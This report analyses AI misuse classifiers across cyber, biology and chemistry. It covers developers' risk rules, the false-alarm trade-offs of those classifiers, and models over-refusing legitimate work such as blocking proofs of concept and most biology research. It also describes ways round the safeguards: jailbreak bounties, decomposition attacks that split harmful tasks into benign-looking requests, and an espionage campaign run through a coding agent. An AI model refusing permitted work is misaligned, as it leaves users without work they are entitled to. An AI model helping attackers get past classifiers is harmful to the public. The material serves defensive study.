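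*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, 2026) examines whether monitors can detect when a long interaction turns harmful, as well as whether it does. The benchmark marks a window in each harmful conversation, from when the AI agent first commits to doing something harmful to when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window, because an earlier alarm would disrupt innocent work and a later one would come too late to recover stolen data. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, ranking the harmful one higher about 95% of the time when the attacker had split up the task. But every monitor tested was poor at placing its first alarm inside the window. Monitoring whole conversations may therefore help a developer decide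 whom to ban more than it helps stop an attack in progress.

The other reason is that much of the harm happens outside the model, where a classifier has no influence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and that it impedes good uses along with bad ones. The paper calls for societies to reduce the damage that a given capability does once it has spread. In cyber, that could mean finding and patching flaws faster. In biology, companies that sell made-to-order DNA could check what their customers are ordering, so that someone with dangerous instructions still cannot get the material.

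Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to everyone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nonproliferation is brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society. These arguments are about controlling AI in general, but they also apply to a classifier on one company's model, because an attacker whom Fable 5 turns away can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The three open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' study rarely refused and completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks.

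Removing dangerous knowledge during training belongs here too, because a model cannot reveal something it never learned, however an attacker phrases the request. The Frontier Model Forum describes such methods as still largely experimental for cyber, and few developers use them there.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from January 2024, makes the most explicit argument that a company need not wait for an unbreakable filter. At the time, users could jailbreak models into almost anything. The paper considers what a company could do about catastrophic misuse if that never changed, and focuses on how the company serves its models to customers. The classifiers of 2026 are much harder to break than anything available then, which weakens the premise. But it still partly holds, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end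 of 2025.

### How developers combine them

In practice the three approaches depend on each other. A company that wants to check identities only for risky work needs a classifier to recognise that work, and one that keeps a record for each account needs information to record. OpenAI used the output of its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor to send some requests to a weaker model, add to users' records and find cases for its investigators. It also invited people doing a lot of high-risk work to apply for verified access. One classifier served all these purposes, but its low precision mattered less for some than for others, because a mistaken flag that only adds a line to a user's record does that user little harm unless it happens repeatedly.

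Anthropic likewise combines its classifiers with other safeguards, including verification programmes in both cyber and the life sciences, as *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. No major developer appears to think a classifier is enough on its own in any domain.

### Where they disagree

The three views lead to different next steps. Someone who thinks the gaps reflect differences in effort would work for another month on the cyber constitution, better training data and more red-teaming. Someone who thinks the text alone can't show whether a request is misuse would hire people to vet hospitals, laboratories and security firms, because a better classifier will still give the same words the same score, whoever sends them. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities to spread anyway would fund patches. One OpenAI document describes a similar shift in priorities. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the company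 put limits on attackers first, but it expected powerful cyber capabilities to spread quickly and thought support for defenders would be "centrally important" in the medium term. At the same time, it promised $10 million in credits for defensive security work.

The views also differ on whether engineers can eliminate a domain's false alarms. The best evidence that they can is Anthropic's August 2026 update, which cut the biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85%. But these false alarms were the easy ones to remove, because the launch version was so broad that it caught an unusually large amount of harmless work. The requests still blocked were mainly dual-use research that the rules covered, along with requests within a smaller safety margin.

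The cyber results are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives with the next version, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes this partly to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A rule change like this lets more users through even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart. Anthropic does not report how much of the reduction came from the rule change and how much from a better classifier.

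Saebo and colleagues' results let us roughly separate the two kinds of false alarm. GPT-6 Astra refused 162 of the 587 requests that they considered safe. All but five of these were for proofs of concept, so almost every refusal came from treating a whole type of request as too dangerous. Opus 5.5 refused the same 157 proofs of concept and also about half of the 430 requests to only find and explain a flaw. Astra refused only five of those 430 while still refusing everything risky on the test, so it is reasonable to expect that engineering can fix nearly all false alarms of this second kind.

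Before the experts agreed on final ratings, any two of them gave a proof of concept the same rating, safe or risky, about 82% of the time, even with a detailed guide and no time pressure. A classifier trained on their judgments would inherit that uncertainty, and a developer that feared the consequences of a mistake would have to block many of the doubtful cases or find out who was asking. Still, the experts agreed far more often than not, so blocking all 157 is more cautious than the content of the requests requires.

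How far each view holds in a given domain depends on four questions of fact:

1. How much of the knowledge that an attacker needs do legitimate workers in the same field need as well?
2. How easily can an attacker split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless?
3. How much does a false alarm cost the person whose work it interrupts, and the people who depend on that work?
4. How accurately can anyone measure what the model adds to an attacker's existing abilities?

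## How far harmful and legitimate work share the same knowledge

Developers have to judge how much harmful and legitimate work overlap when they write rules for a classifier, because the rules must place each kind of work on one side of a line or the other. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published outlines of their rules. In both cyber and biology, the rules include a dual-use category between harmful and legitimate work, but different facts determine whether a request falls into it.

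### The rules for cyber

Anthropic published its four cyber categories after it brought Fable 5 back into service, which *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July. Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware, and sabotage of physical systems such as power and water supplies. Defenders also use some of the techniques on the list. Security teams regularly practise evading detection software, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with this because it is so common in real attacks and can do so much harm.

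High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, exploit development and security assessments of sensitive infrastructure such as payment networks. Low-risk dual use tends to be defensive and includes scanning publicly accessible systems, though Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of these requests as part of the safety margin. Benign use includes debugging, patching, responding to break-ins and teaching.

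A small change of purpose can move a request from benign to prohibited. Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works) as benign but prohibits debugging malware. Both take much the same skill, but a classifier can usually tell them apart because the user has to say whether they want an explanation or a working program.

OpenAI's cyber taxonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex has three levels. Low-risk dual use is legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation, vulnerability research by AI agents and large-scale scanning, as long as the work doesn't involve stealing data, deploying malware or causing damage. Harmful actions are unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, uses the same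 three levels.

Whether an action is harmful depends on permission and ownership, and a request often contains no reliable evidence of either. OpenAI's response to a risky request therefore depended partly on what else it could observe. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, it blocked high-risk messages from customers whose data it did not retain, unless they had joined its access programme. When it retained data, it monitored accounts and acted against malicious users afterwards. A penetration tester's request could therefore be answered on one service and blocked on another.

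### The rules for biology

OpenAI's biology rules also have three levels, which it set out in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and repeated in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Biological weaponisation is help with steps that come from real weapons work and are unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use is any help that makes a meaningful difference to someone designing, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, such as a virus. Low-risk dual use is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

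OpenAI separates the two dual-use levels by how practical the help is and which agent it involves. The user's purpose doesn't affect the level, and OpenAI explicitly includes vaccine and drug research in the high-risk one. It trained its models to refuse all help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

Anthropic describes its August 2026 boundary for Fable 5 by field. Users can ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and clinicians can get more help with their patients. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks in November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*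 (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Level | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Malware, sabotage, hiding from detection | Unauthorised or destructive acts on others' systems | Weapons work with no likely legitimate use |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Complex exploitation, large-scale scanning | Practical help with a self-replicating agent |
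| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Educational or legitimate work that could aid an attack | General explanations |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, teaching | Not named | Not named |

A developer can refuse everything in OpenAI's weaponisation level with almost no effect on honest biologists, who have little reason to ask for it. But refusing everything on Anthropic's prohibited cyber list denies defenders some everyday techniques. In biology, safety and usefulness conflict mostly one level down, in work that OpenAI calls high-risk dual use.

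### Vulnerability finding, vaccines and captopril

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Someone has to find it before anyone can fix it, and defenders and attackers search in much the same way. Security researchers have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly, and Anthropic agrees. But an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch. For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore divided vulnerability finding by difficulty. It let the model look for flaws that other widely available models could find, but not for harder ones.

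This rule is hard for a classifier to apply because nobody knows for certain how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the difficulty changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The original rule would also have stopped Fable from looking for the flaws that ordinary defenders most need help with, which are the ones other models miss. Pogorelec reports that in an unnamed security firm's tests, one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried.

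In September 2026 Anthropic moved the line to exploit development, although Fable 5.1 still handed over requests to scan compiled programs. Anthropic does not explain this exception. One plausible reason is that the people who maintain a program usually have its source code, the version programmers write and read, while an outsider often has only the compiled version that runs on a computer. The type of file would then be weak evidence of who is asking, since anyone can download open-source code and many honest testers work from compiled programs.

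OpenAI drew a similar line for GPT-6 Astra. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Both companies now separate knowing about a flaw from exploiting it, and a classifier can detect the shift from one to the other in the text. This restriction can also hinder defenders, who often need proof-of-concept exploits.

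Harmful and legitimate work are harder to separate in biology. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, so its makers need many of the same skills as an attacker. The strain may differ, and the product is used differently, but a question about why a culture keeps failing can read the same in either project.

The snake venom research that led to the blood-pressure drug captopril overlapped with harmful work in the effect the scientists were studying, so a rule against studying how toxins harm the body would have covered it from the start. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published biology rules would treat the research differently. Venom does not replicate, so the research falls outside OpenAI's high-risk level, although the company's chemistry rules might cover it. Anthropic's block on toxicology would send it to the weaker model.

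A request that names a dangerous agent can also be legitimate. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, design proteins that bind tightly to chosen targets, which is an early step in developing many drugs. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. A filter triggered by the virus's name would have blocked a possible step towards a treatment.

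OpenAI's tests for dangerous capability suggest that harmful and legitimate biology share much of the same laboratory knowledge. Three of the four biology tests it used for GPT-5.3-Codex consist of troubleshooting that any biologist might do. One has 108 questions about commonly published procedures with errors inserted, another has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and a third draws on 52 procedures that scientists with PhDs had used in their own work. OpenAI takes a high score as a sign that the model could help an attacker, but the same score would also suggest that it could help a legitimate laboratory. These tests cover only laboratory skills, and a weapons project also involves steps with no legitimate counterpart, which a classifier has a better chance of catching.

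### How overlap turns into false alarms

A simple model with invented figures shows how much overlap matters. Suppose a classifier gives harmless requests an average score of 0 and harmful requests an average score of d. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie within one point of the group's average. The larger d is, the less the two curves overlap.

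Now suppose the developer wants to catch 95% of harmful requests. In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the threshold has to be d − 1.645. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that score above this threshold:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(d − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that lies below x.

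| Separation (d) | Threshold | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.645 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.355 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.355 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 2.355 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3.355 | 0.04% |

When the separation falls from 4 to 2, the false positive rate rises about fortyfold. If the developer instead keeps the threshold at 2.355, the classifier still flags only 0.9% of harmless requests, but it catches just 36% of harmful ones.

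Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the model is useful for interpreting published results. For example, monitors in the University of Oxford's benchmark reached 95% ranking accuracy on split-up tasks, which corresponds to a d of about 2.3 under the assumptions here. At that d, a developer would have to flag about a quarter of the harmless conversations to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

### What training can and cannot separate

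Better training raises d when requests contain useful facts that the classifier has not yet learned to use. Results from recent models suggest that developers still had such facts to use. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. Penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research remained off limits, so the drop probably came more from better separation of harmful and legitimate requests, or from a smaller safety margin, than from new rules.

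OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar gain from training the model itself, with Astra handling unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refusing fewer harmless ones. That result covers difficult requests on many subjects, but the share of benign requests that Astra answered on SecureBio's biology test fell slightly, so the improvement may not extend to biology.

Training cannot help when a request lacks the facts that distinguish harmful from legitimate use. If a hired tester and an intruder send the same words, d is 0, and a threshold that stops 95% of such intruders also stops 95% of such testers. Anthropic's product range reflects this limit. Organisations doing beneficial work in cyber or biology can apply for Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

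Attackers also try to lower d. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous biological tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier may therefore have a high d on plainly worded test requests but a much lower d against the attackers the developer most wants to stop.

A classifier's d also depends on which two groups the developer is trying to separate. A classifier may recognise virology very accurately, and so have a high d under its own rules, yet be unable to tell a vaccine developer from an attacker. Biology rules depend largely on subject and practical detail, both of which appear in the text, so a classifier can learn to apply them accurately. Cyber rules that depend on authorisation are harder to apply accurately.

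This may partly explain why OpenAI's first cyber monitor raised more false alarms than its biology monitor on their respective test sets. OpenAI reports that the cyber monitor also caught a smaller share of risky user prompts (77.8%) than of risky answers (88.8%). A prompt can be vague about what the user wants, but an answer has to contain the exploit or the procedure to be useful.

Human experts have trouble applying the rules too. OpenAI had red-teamers spend 2,151 hours looking for exchanges that its cyber monitor should have blocked but did not. They submitted 279 reports, and OpenAI confirmed 132, accepting a report only if two expert reviewers agreed. Disagreement between reviewers may not explain every rejection, but OpenAI lists disagreement among experts on borderline cases as a remaining weakness of its cyber rules. It lists the same weakness for biology, where it leans towards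 refusal in doubtful cases.

### Limiting detail instead of judging intent

A developer who often can't tell what a user intends can try to make intent matter less. OpenAI's safe-completion training does this by judging the model's answer instead of the user's purpose. Older refusal training taught a model either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the rules allowed the request. This worked poorly for dual-use subjects, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. Safe-completion training teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. If a user asks about a failing virus culture, the model might explain how such cultures work in general but not correct the user's procedure.

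OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 and compared the new reasoning model with o3, an older model trained to refuse. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, GPT-5 stayed within the rules 92.1% of the time and o3 82.9%. In a separate head-to-head comparison, OpenAI's red-teamers judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%. That is a modest advantage, and the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also reports that, in controlled experiments, safe completions made answers safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and substantially more helpful overall.

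Safe completion reduces outright refusals, and it fits biology well because OpenAI's biology rules already depend on how detailed an answer is. A student who asks about viruses gets a useful overview instead of a refusal. The same overview is of little use to a specialist, such as a virologist who already knows the theory and needs to fix a failing experiment.

Safe completions fit cyber less well. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to use them for high-risk dual-use requests, and the model can explain a flaw or suggest a patch without writing an exploit. But exploit code is hard to make less detailed, because a tester needs code that works and an attacker can use that same code. Coding agents make this harder still because they act on systems as well as describe them, and an action such as scanning a network can't be made less detailed the way an explanation can.

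OpenAI's published cyber scores do not measure how often this leaves defenders without help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking avoided unsafe answers 97.8% of the time on a set of difficult prompts from real use, up from 86.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. A model could score well by giving vague answers to everyone, including defenders.

Attackers can also jailbreak a model trained for safe completion. AISI found several ways to overcome GPT-5's built-in refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's separate output monitor caught the results in most cases, but one jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI began patching it. Safe completion therefore still needs a classifier to back it up, and the classifier needs a rule about how much detail is too much.

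### Is cyber more dual-use than biology?

In cybersecurity, the difference between a penetration tester's work and a crime is often a contract that the model has no access to, and even Anthropic's prohibited list contains techniques that defenders use. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI could define a top level that honest researchers hardly need.

But this comparison is between security professionals and biology users in general. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described much advanced AI use as dual-use, and gave cybersecurity professionals and biology researchers as its examples. The work of a virologist who grows pathogens is not obviously further from misuse than that of a penetration tester who writes exploits.

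By November 2026 Fable's users could look for software vulnerabilities, but most biology research was still blocked. This difference doesn't establish that harmful and legitimate work overlap more in biology. Even if the overlap were the same in both fields, a developer would block more in the field where it was more worried about missing a harmful request, and Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic.

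How far harmful and legitimate work overlap depends on which users one counts, as the invented scores from the earlier illustration show. Suppose harmful biology requests average 4, professional virology averages 2 and everyday health questions average 0. To catch 95% of the harmful requests, the developer sets the threshold at 2.355. The classifier then flags 0.9% of the health questions and 36% of the virology requests. If virologists send 1% of the harmless requests, the overall false positive rate is only about 1.3%, even though more than a third of the virologists' requests fail.

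If cyber has the same three averages, with debugging in place of health questions and penetration testing in place of virology, the only difference is that penetration testers send 10% of the harmless requests. The overall false positive rate is then about 4.4%. This makes cyber appear more than three times as dual-use as biology, even though penetration testers are wrongly flagged no more often than virologists, and programmers no more often than patients.

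The real averages probably differ too. Programmers spend much of their time looking for faults in code, and some of those faults are vulnerabilities, whereas a question about a blood test has little to do with growing a virus. Everyday software work is therefore likely to be closer to misuse than everyday health questions are. Professional work is harder to rank. A tester and an intruder may carry out all the same steps and differ only in whether they have permission. A vaccine developer and an attacker share many laboratory methods but need different things once they have grown the pathogen.

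Published figures rarely separate these groups of users. Anthropic's early results for Fable 5.2, for example, pool users of its chat app, coding tool and office assistant. Biology is probably easier than cyber to screen without disturbing many people on a general chatbot, where few biology questions come from virologists. It may not be easier for a developer whose customers are vaccine laboratories and security firms.

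## Why chemistry does not simply follow biology

Developers publish very little about chemistry on its own. They usually put chemical and biological weapons in one risk category, with a shared capability threshold and often a shared set of safeguards. Making either kind of weapon takes laboratory skill, but grouping them makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard that officially covers both works for chemistry. It also hides differences that matter to anyone writing the rules.

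### OpenAI's biological and chemical category

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as highly capable in its "Biological and Chemical" category. Although the category includes chemistry, OpenAI described the threshold for high capability as meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm. It based the safeguards on how an attacker might acquire or modify a respiratory virus, and its threat taxonomy and first-stage filter were both about biology. It published no chemical taxonomy with ChatGPT agent, or with GPT-5 a month later.

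As described, this design would let a question about a nerve agent through the first filter because it is about chemistry. The real system was probably broader, since OpenAI screened GPT-5's answers for both biological and chemical risk, even for business customers whose data it did not keep. But OpenAI has not published what chemical content it looked for or how much it caught.

Like the snake venom research, other work on toxins (poisons made by living things) falls outside OpenAI's high-risk biology level. But when OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices, it quizzed them on abrin, a plant toxin, as well as anthrax, a bacterial disease. Plainly hostile requests about abrin could still count as weaponisation.

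The GPT-5.6 rules of July 2026 come closer to covering chemistry. In the joint category, OpenAI restricts some dual-use help, such as advice on better ways to produce or alter a toxin, or on running a restricted process at a larger scale. The monitoring system caught 94.8% of the test cases it should have caught in biology and 80.6% in cyber, but OpenAI gives no figure for chemistry. Its system card for GPT-5.5, published in April, has a similar gap. Under "Biological and Chemical Safeguards", OpenAI lists only one subsection, on testing the biological safeguards.

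OpenAI concentrates on biology tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. All ten capability tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra are biological. This is a sensible way to decide when to turn safeguards on if models become dangerous in biology before chemistry, because the safeguards then cover chemistry early. But a virology test could miss a model that improved faster at chemistry. It also can't show whether the safeguards, once on, stop chemical requests.

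### Anthropic's chemical weapons test

Anthropic began with chemistry. For a week in February 2025, it invited the public to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its new classifiers. To win the top prize, a participant had to use one universal jailbreak to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. A real attacker would have had a harder time. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas an attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses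 as they appeared.

In an earlier bounty covering all CBRN subjects, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. This does not establish that chemistry is harder to defend, because at a rate of one success per 3,700 hours, testers would find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours nearly half the time. The earlier prototype also refused far more innocent requests.

Some of the best-known figures for the general design come from chemistry too. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude, and 86% succeeded without classifiers but only 4.4% with them. Those classifiers used the chemical-weapons constitution, so citing the results as evidence about biology or cyber is extrapolation.

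Three months later, Anthropic put classifiers on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4, but initially left chemistry out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets one threshold for all CBRN weapons, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or deploy them. But Anthropic says in a footnote that the classifiers were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering extending them to some other threats. To avoid encouraging misuse, it withheld details of the threats it had prioritised, so outsiders cannot tell exactly why it didn't include chemistry from the start.

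Fable 5's classifiers covered chemistry, but Anthropic has not published separate error rates for the chemical rules. Anthropic still assesses chemical and biological weapons together, with one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention offers

People who write rules for chemistry can start from an international list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and almost every country has joined it. Its three schedules list toxic substances and the chemicals used to make them, grouped largely by how much legitimate use they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, uses the schedules to decide what companies must declare and which sites to inspect.

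| Schedule | Legitimate use | Example | What a classifier might allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | Sarin, mustard gas | History, detection and medical treatment |
| 2 | Some, but not on a large commercial scale | BZ, an incapacitating agent | The above, and some research |
| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used in making plastics | The above, and running a plant safely |

The last column is an illustration, since the Convention has no rules for AI. But the schedules already reflect two judgements that a rule-writer needs, how dangerous a substance is and how many honest people work with it. Linder and colleagues had to ask security experts for similar judgements on each request. Some entries cover whole families of molecules with a common structure, so a chemist or a program can check whether a new molecule belongs even if nobody has named it.

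A good rule must also specify what the user wants to do with the substance. Anthropic did not intend its 2025 measures to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, but concedes that they often did. Knowing the formula gets a novice no closer to a weapon. Anthropic's experts thought most of the danger lay in help with long projects that require repeated exchanges. The sample constitution from Sharma and colleagues likewise forbids a particular activity, purification, for restricted chemicals.

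### Why a list is not enough

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules do not include chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water and armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Lists also go out of date. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a Novichok, a group that the Convention's members agreed to add only in 2019. Until then, a filter that matched names against the schedules would have missed it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) showed that software for predicting toxicity could also propose new toxic molecules, which no list of names could include in advance.

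A rule can also block legitimate questions. Doctors have used one of the nitrogen mustards, which are in Schedule 1, to treat cancer, so a rule that blocked every question about Schedule 1 substances would block an oncologist's question about that drug.

The Convention deals with both problems through the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but counts as a chemical weapon in a bomb. Inspectors use the schedules mainly to decide where to look.

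This gives a chemical classifier the same problem developers face in cyber, where a request seldom contains reliable evidence of intent. The requirement about types and quantities is more useful because a request may mention them. An inspector can compare a factory's stocks with its declared business, and a classifier could similarly compare a user's stated purpose with the substance and scale they ask about. Someone who claims to be testing water samples but wants to produce a toxic chemical in bulk has given inconsistent information. A careful attacker would invent a more consistent story, and the classifier cannot inspect a site to check it. No major developer has published a test of such a rule.

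### Lists in biology and cyber

Biology has lists too, including the United States government's list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that laboratories need permission to hold. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in December 2026 that the convention also lacks a way to verify compliance and a permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

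A pathogen's name is also less informative than a chemical's. Pure sarin is the same substance wherever it comes from, but two strains of one bacterium can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and researchers can alter either. A list can be used to flag a pathogen for a classifier's attention, but assessing the request also requires information about which strain the user has and what they plan to change.

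Cyber has no international list of forbidden techniques comparable to the schedules. It does have public catalogues of known software flaws, but these are published so that defenders will fix the flaws, and a request that names one may well come from someone installing the patch. A filter built from such a catalogue would therefore block a lot of defensive work and miss the flaws most valuable to an attacker, which are those that nobody has listed yet.

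### Who else asks about toxic chemicals

Safety engineers need to know how far a leak would spread and what it would do to people nearby. Toxicologists study how poisons damage the body and at what dose. Pesticide chemistry overlaps especially closely with weapons research. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for better insecticides, and many insecticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents. A doctor treating a farm worker for pesticide poisoning may therefore ask much the same questions as one treating the victim of a nerve agent attack.

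The people who enforce the Convention also need to ask about scheduled substances. At a workshop in Hangzhou in September 2026, Chinese vice minister Xie Yuansheng offered to work with other countries on AI tools to help prohibit chemical weapons (People's Daily, *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods*, 2026). A model that refused to discuss those weapons would be of little use for this work.

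Much of this work consists of detecting, containing or treating a poison, and a request for help with any of these usually reads differently from a request for help making one. A classifier should be able to make that distinction more easily than it can tell a penetration tester from an intruder. Manufacturers are harder to tell from attackers, because a company that legally produces a Schedule 3 chemical has to know how to make it pure and in bulk, which an attacker would also want to know.

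There is almost no public data on how often classifiers block these users. Anthropic measured a small rise in refusals with its chemical-weapons rules, but the rise was not statistically significant and came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations. If one conversation in a thousand came from a professional who works with toxic chemicals, the sample included only about five such conversations. These users may also have trouble getting an exemption. OpenAI's access programmes are for security work and the life sciences, so a pesticide maker might qualify but a plastics manufacturer probably would not.

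### How chemical harm differs

A chemical agent does not reproduce, so an attacker usually has to make and spread more of it to harm more people. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the people first exposed. This difference is the best argument for OpenAI's decision to put biology first, but it does not apply to everything in the biological category, since anthrax rarely passes from person to person and toxins never do.

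Risk depends on how likely an attack is to succeed as well as on its worst possible outcome. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths, while its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. One group's record cannot settle which kind of weapon is easier to make, but it shows that chemical weapons can be more likely to work, even though their worst case is less catastrophic.

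A simple calculation shows what this means for a classifier's threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the average harm from answering a harmful request and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected harm from answering is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranged, the developer should block whenever p is greater than C / (C + H).

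Suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm in either domain, and that answering a harmful request does 10,000 units of harm in biology and 1,000 in chemistry. The developer should then block biology requests with a probability of harm above about 0.01%, and chemistry requests above about 0.1%. If a request has a 0.05% chance of being harmful, the developer should block it in biology but answer it in chemistry. A single threshold for both would either turn away chemists unnecessarily or let through biology requests that are too risky.

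These figures are invented, and H has to include the chance that an attacker succeeds. If chemical attackers succeed much more often than biological ones, the gap between the thresholds shrinks, and their order could even reverse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published separate thresholds for chemistry and biology, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company makes this adjustment.

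## How easily a harmful task splits into harmless-looking requests

The thresholds worked out for chemistry are based on the assumption that each request has its own probability of harm. This assumption fails when an attacker splits a task into parts, asks for each part separately and combines the answers elsewhere, which researchers call decomposition. The attacker can then get the answer to the whole task even if a classifier correctly judges each part harmless.

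Better training on single exchanges won't stop decomposition, because honest users ask for many of the same parts. The harm comes from combining the parts, which the attacker does on their own computer. Anthropic designed its exchange classifier for fragments scattered through a single request, which still contains the whole task, but in decomposition the whole task never passes through the system.

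Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful task. They wanted questions that a weak, unguarded model would get wrong and a strong, guarded one would refuse. They kept only 50 biology questions from 4,800 machine-written candidates for the main test, and also used a separate cyber set. The weak model split each question, put the parts to the strong model and used the replies to pick a multiple-choice answer. Asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting raised it to 50.6%.

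Some of those right answers will have been guesses, and the models are older than the strongest classifiers of 2026. The team did worse when it split questions that a strong model was willing to answer than when it asked them directly.

### What makes a task easy to split

An attacker who splits a task has to know which parts to ask for, whether each answer is right and how the answers fit together. All of this is fairly easy in software, because programmers already build programs from small components and can usually test a component in seconds.

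*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting worked for 262 of 491 synthetic programming tasks (53%). Each task had a harmful overall purpose that commercial models refused. A small local model divided each task into two to six requests and sent each request once to a guarded service. In the successful cases, the pieces passed their tests and worked together. The rest failed because the code didn't work. A more patient attacker would presumably succeed more often, since each task got only one plan and no retries.

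Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the main public case of task splitting. Attackers gave the company's coding agent small, innocent-looking tasks to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. It noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over a ten-day investigation.

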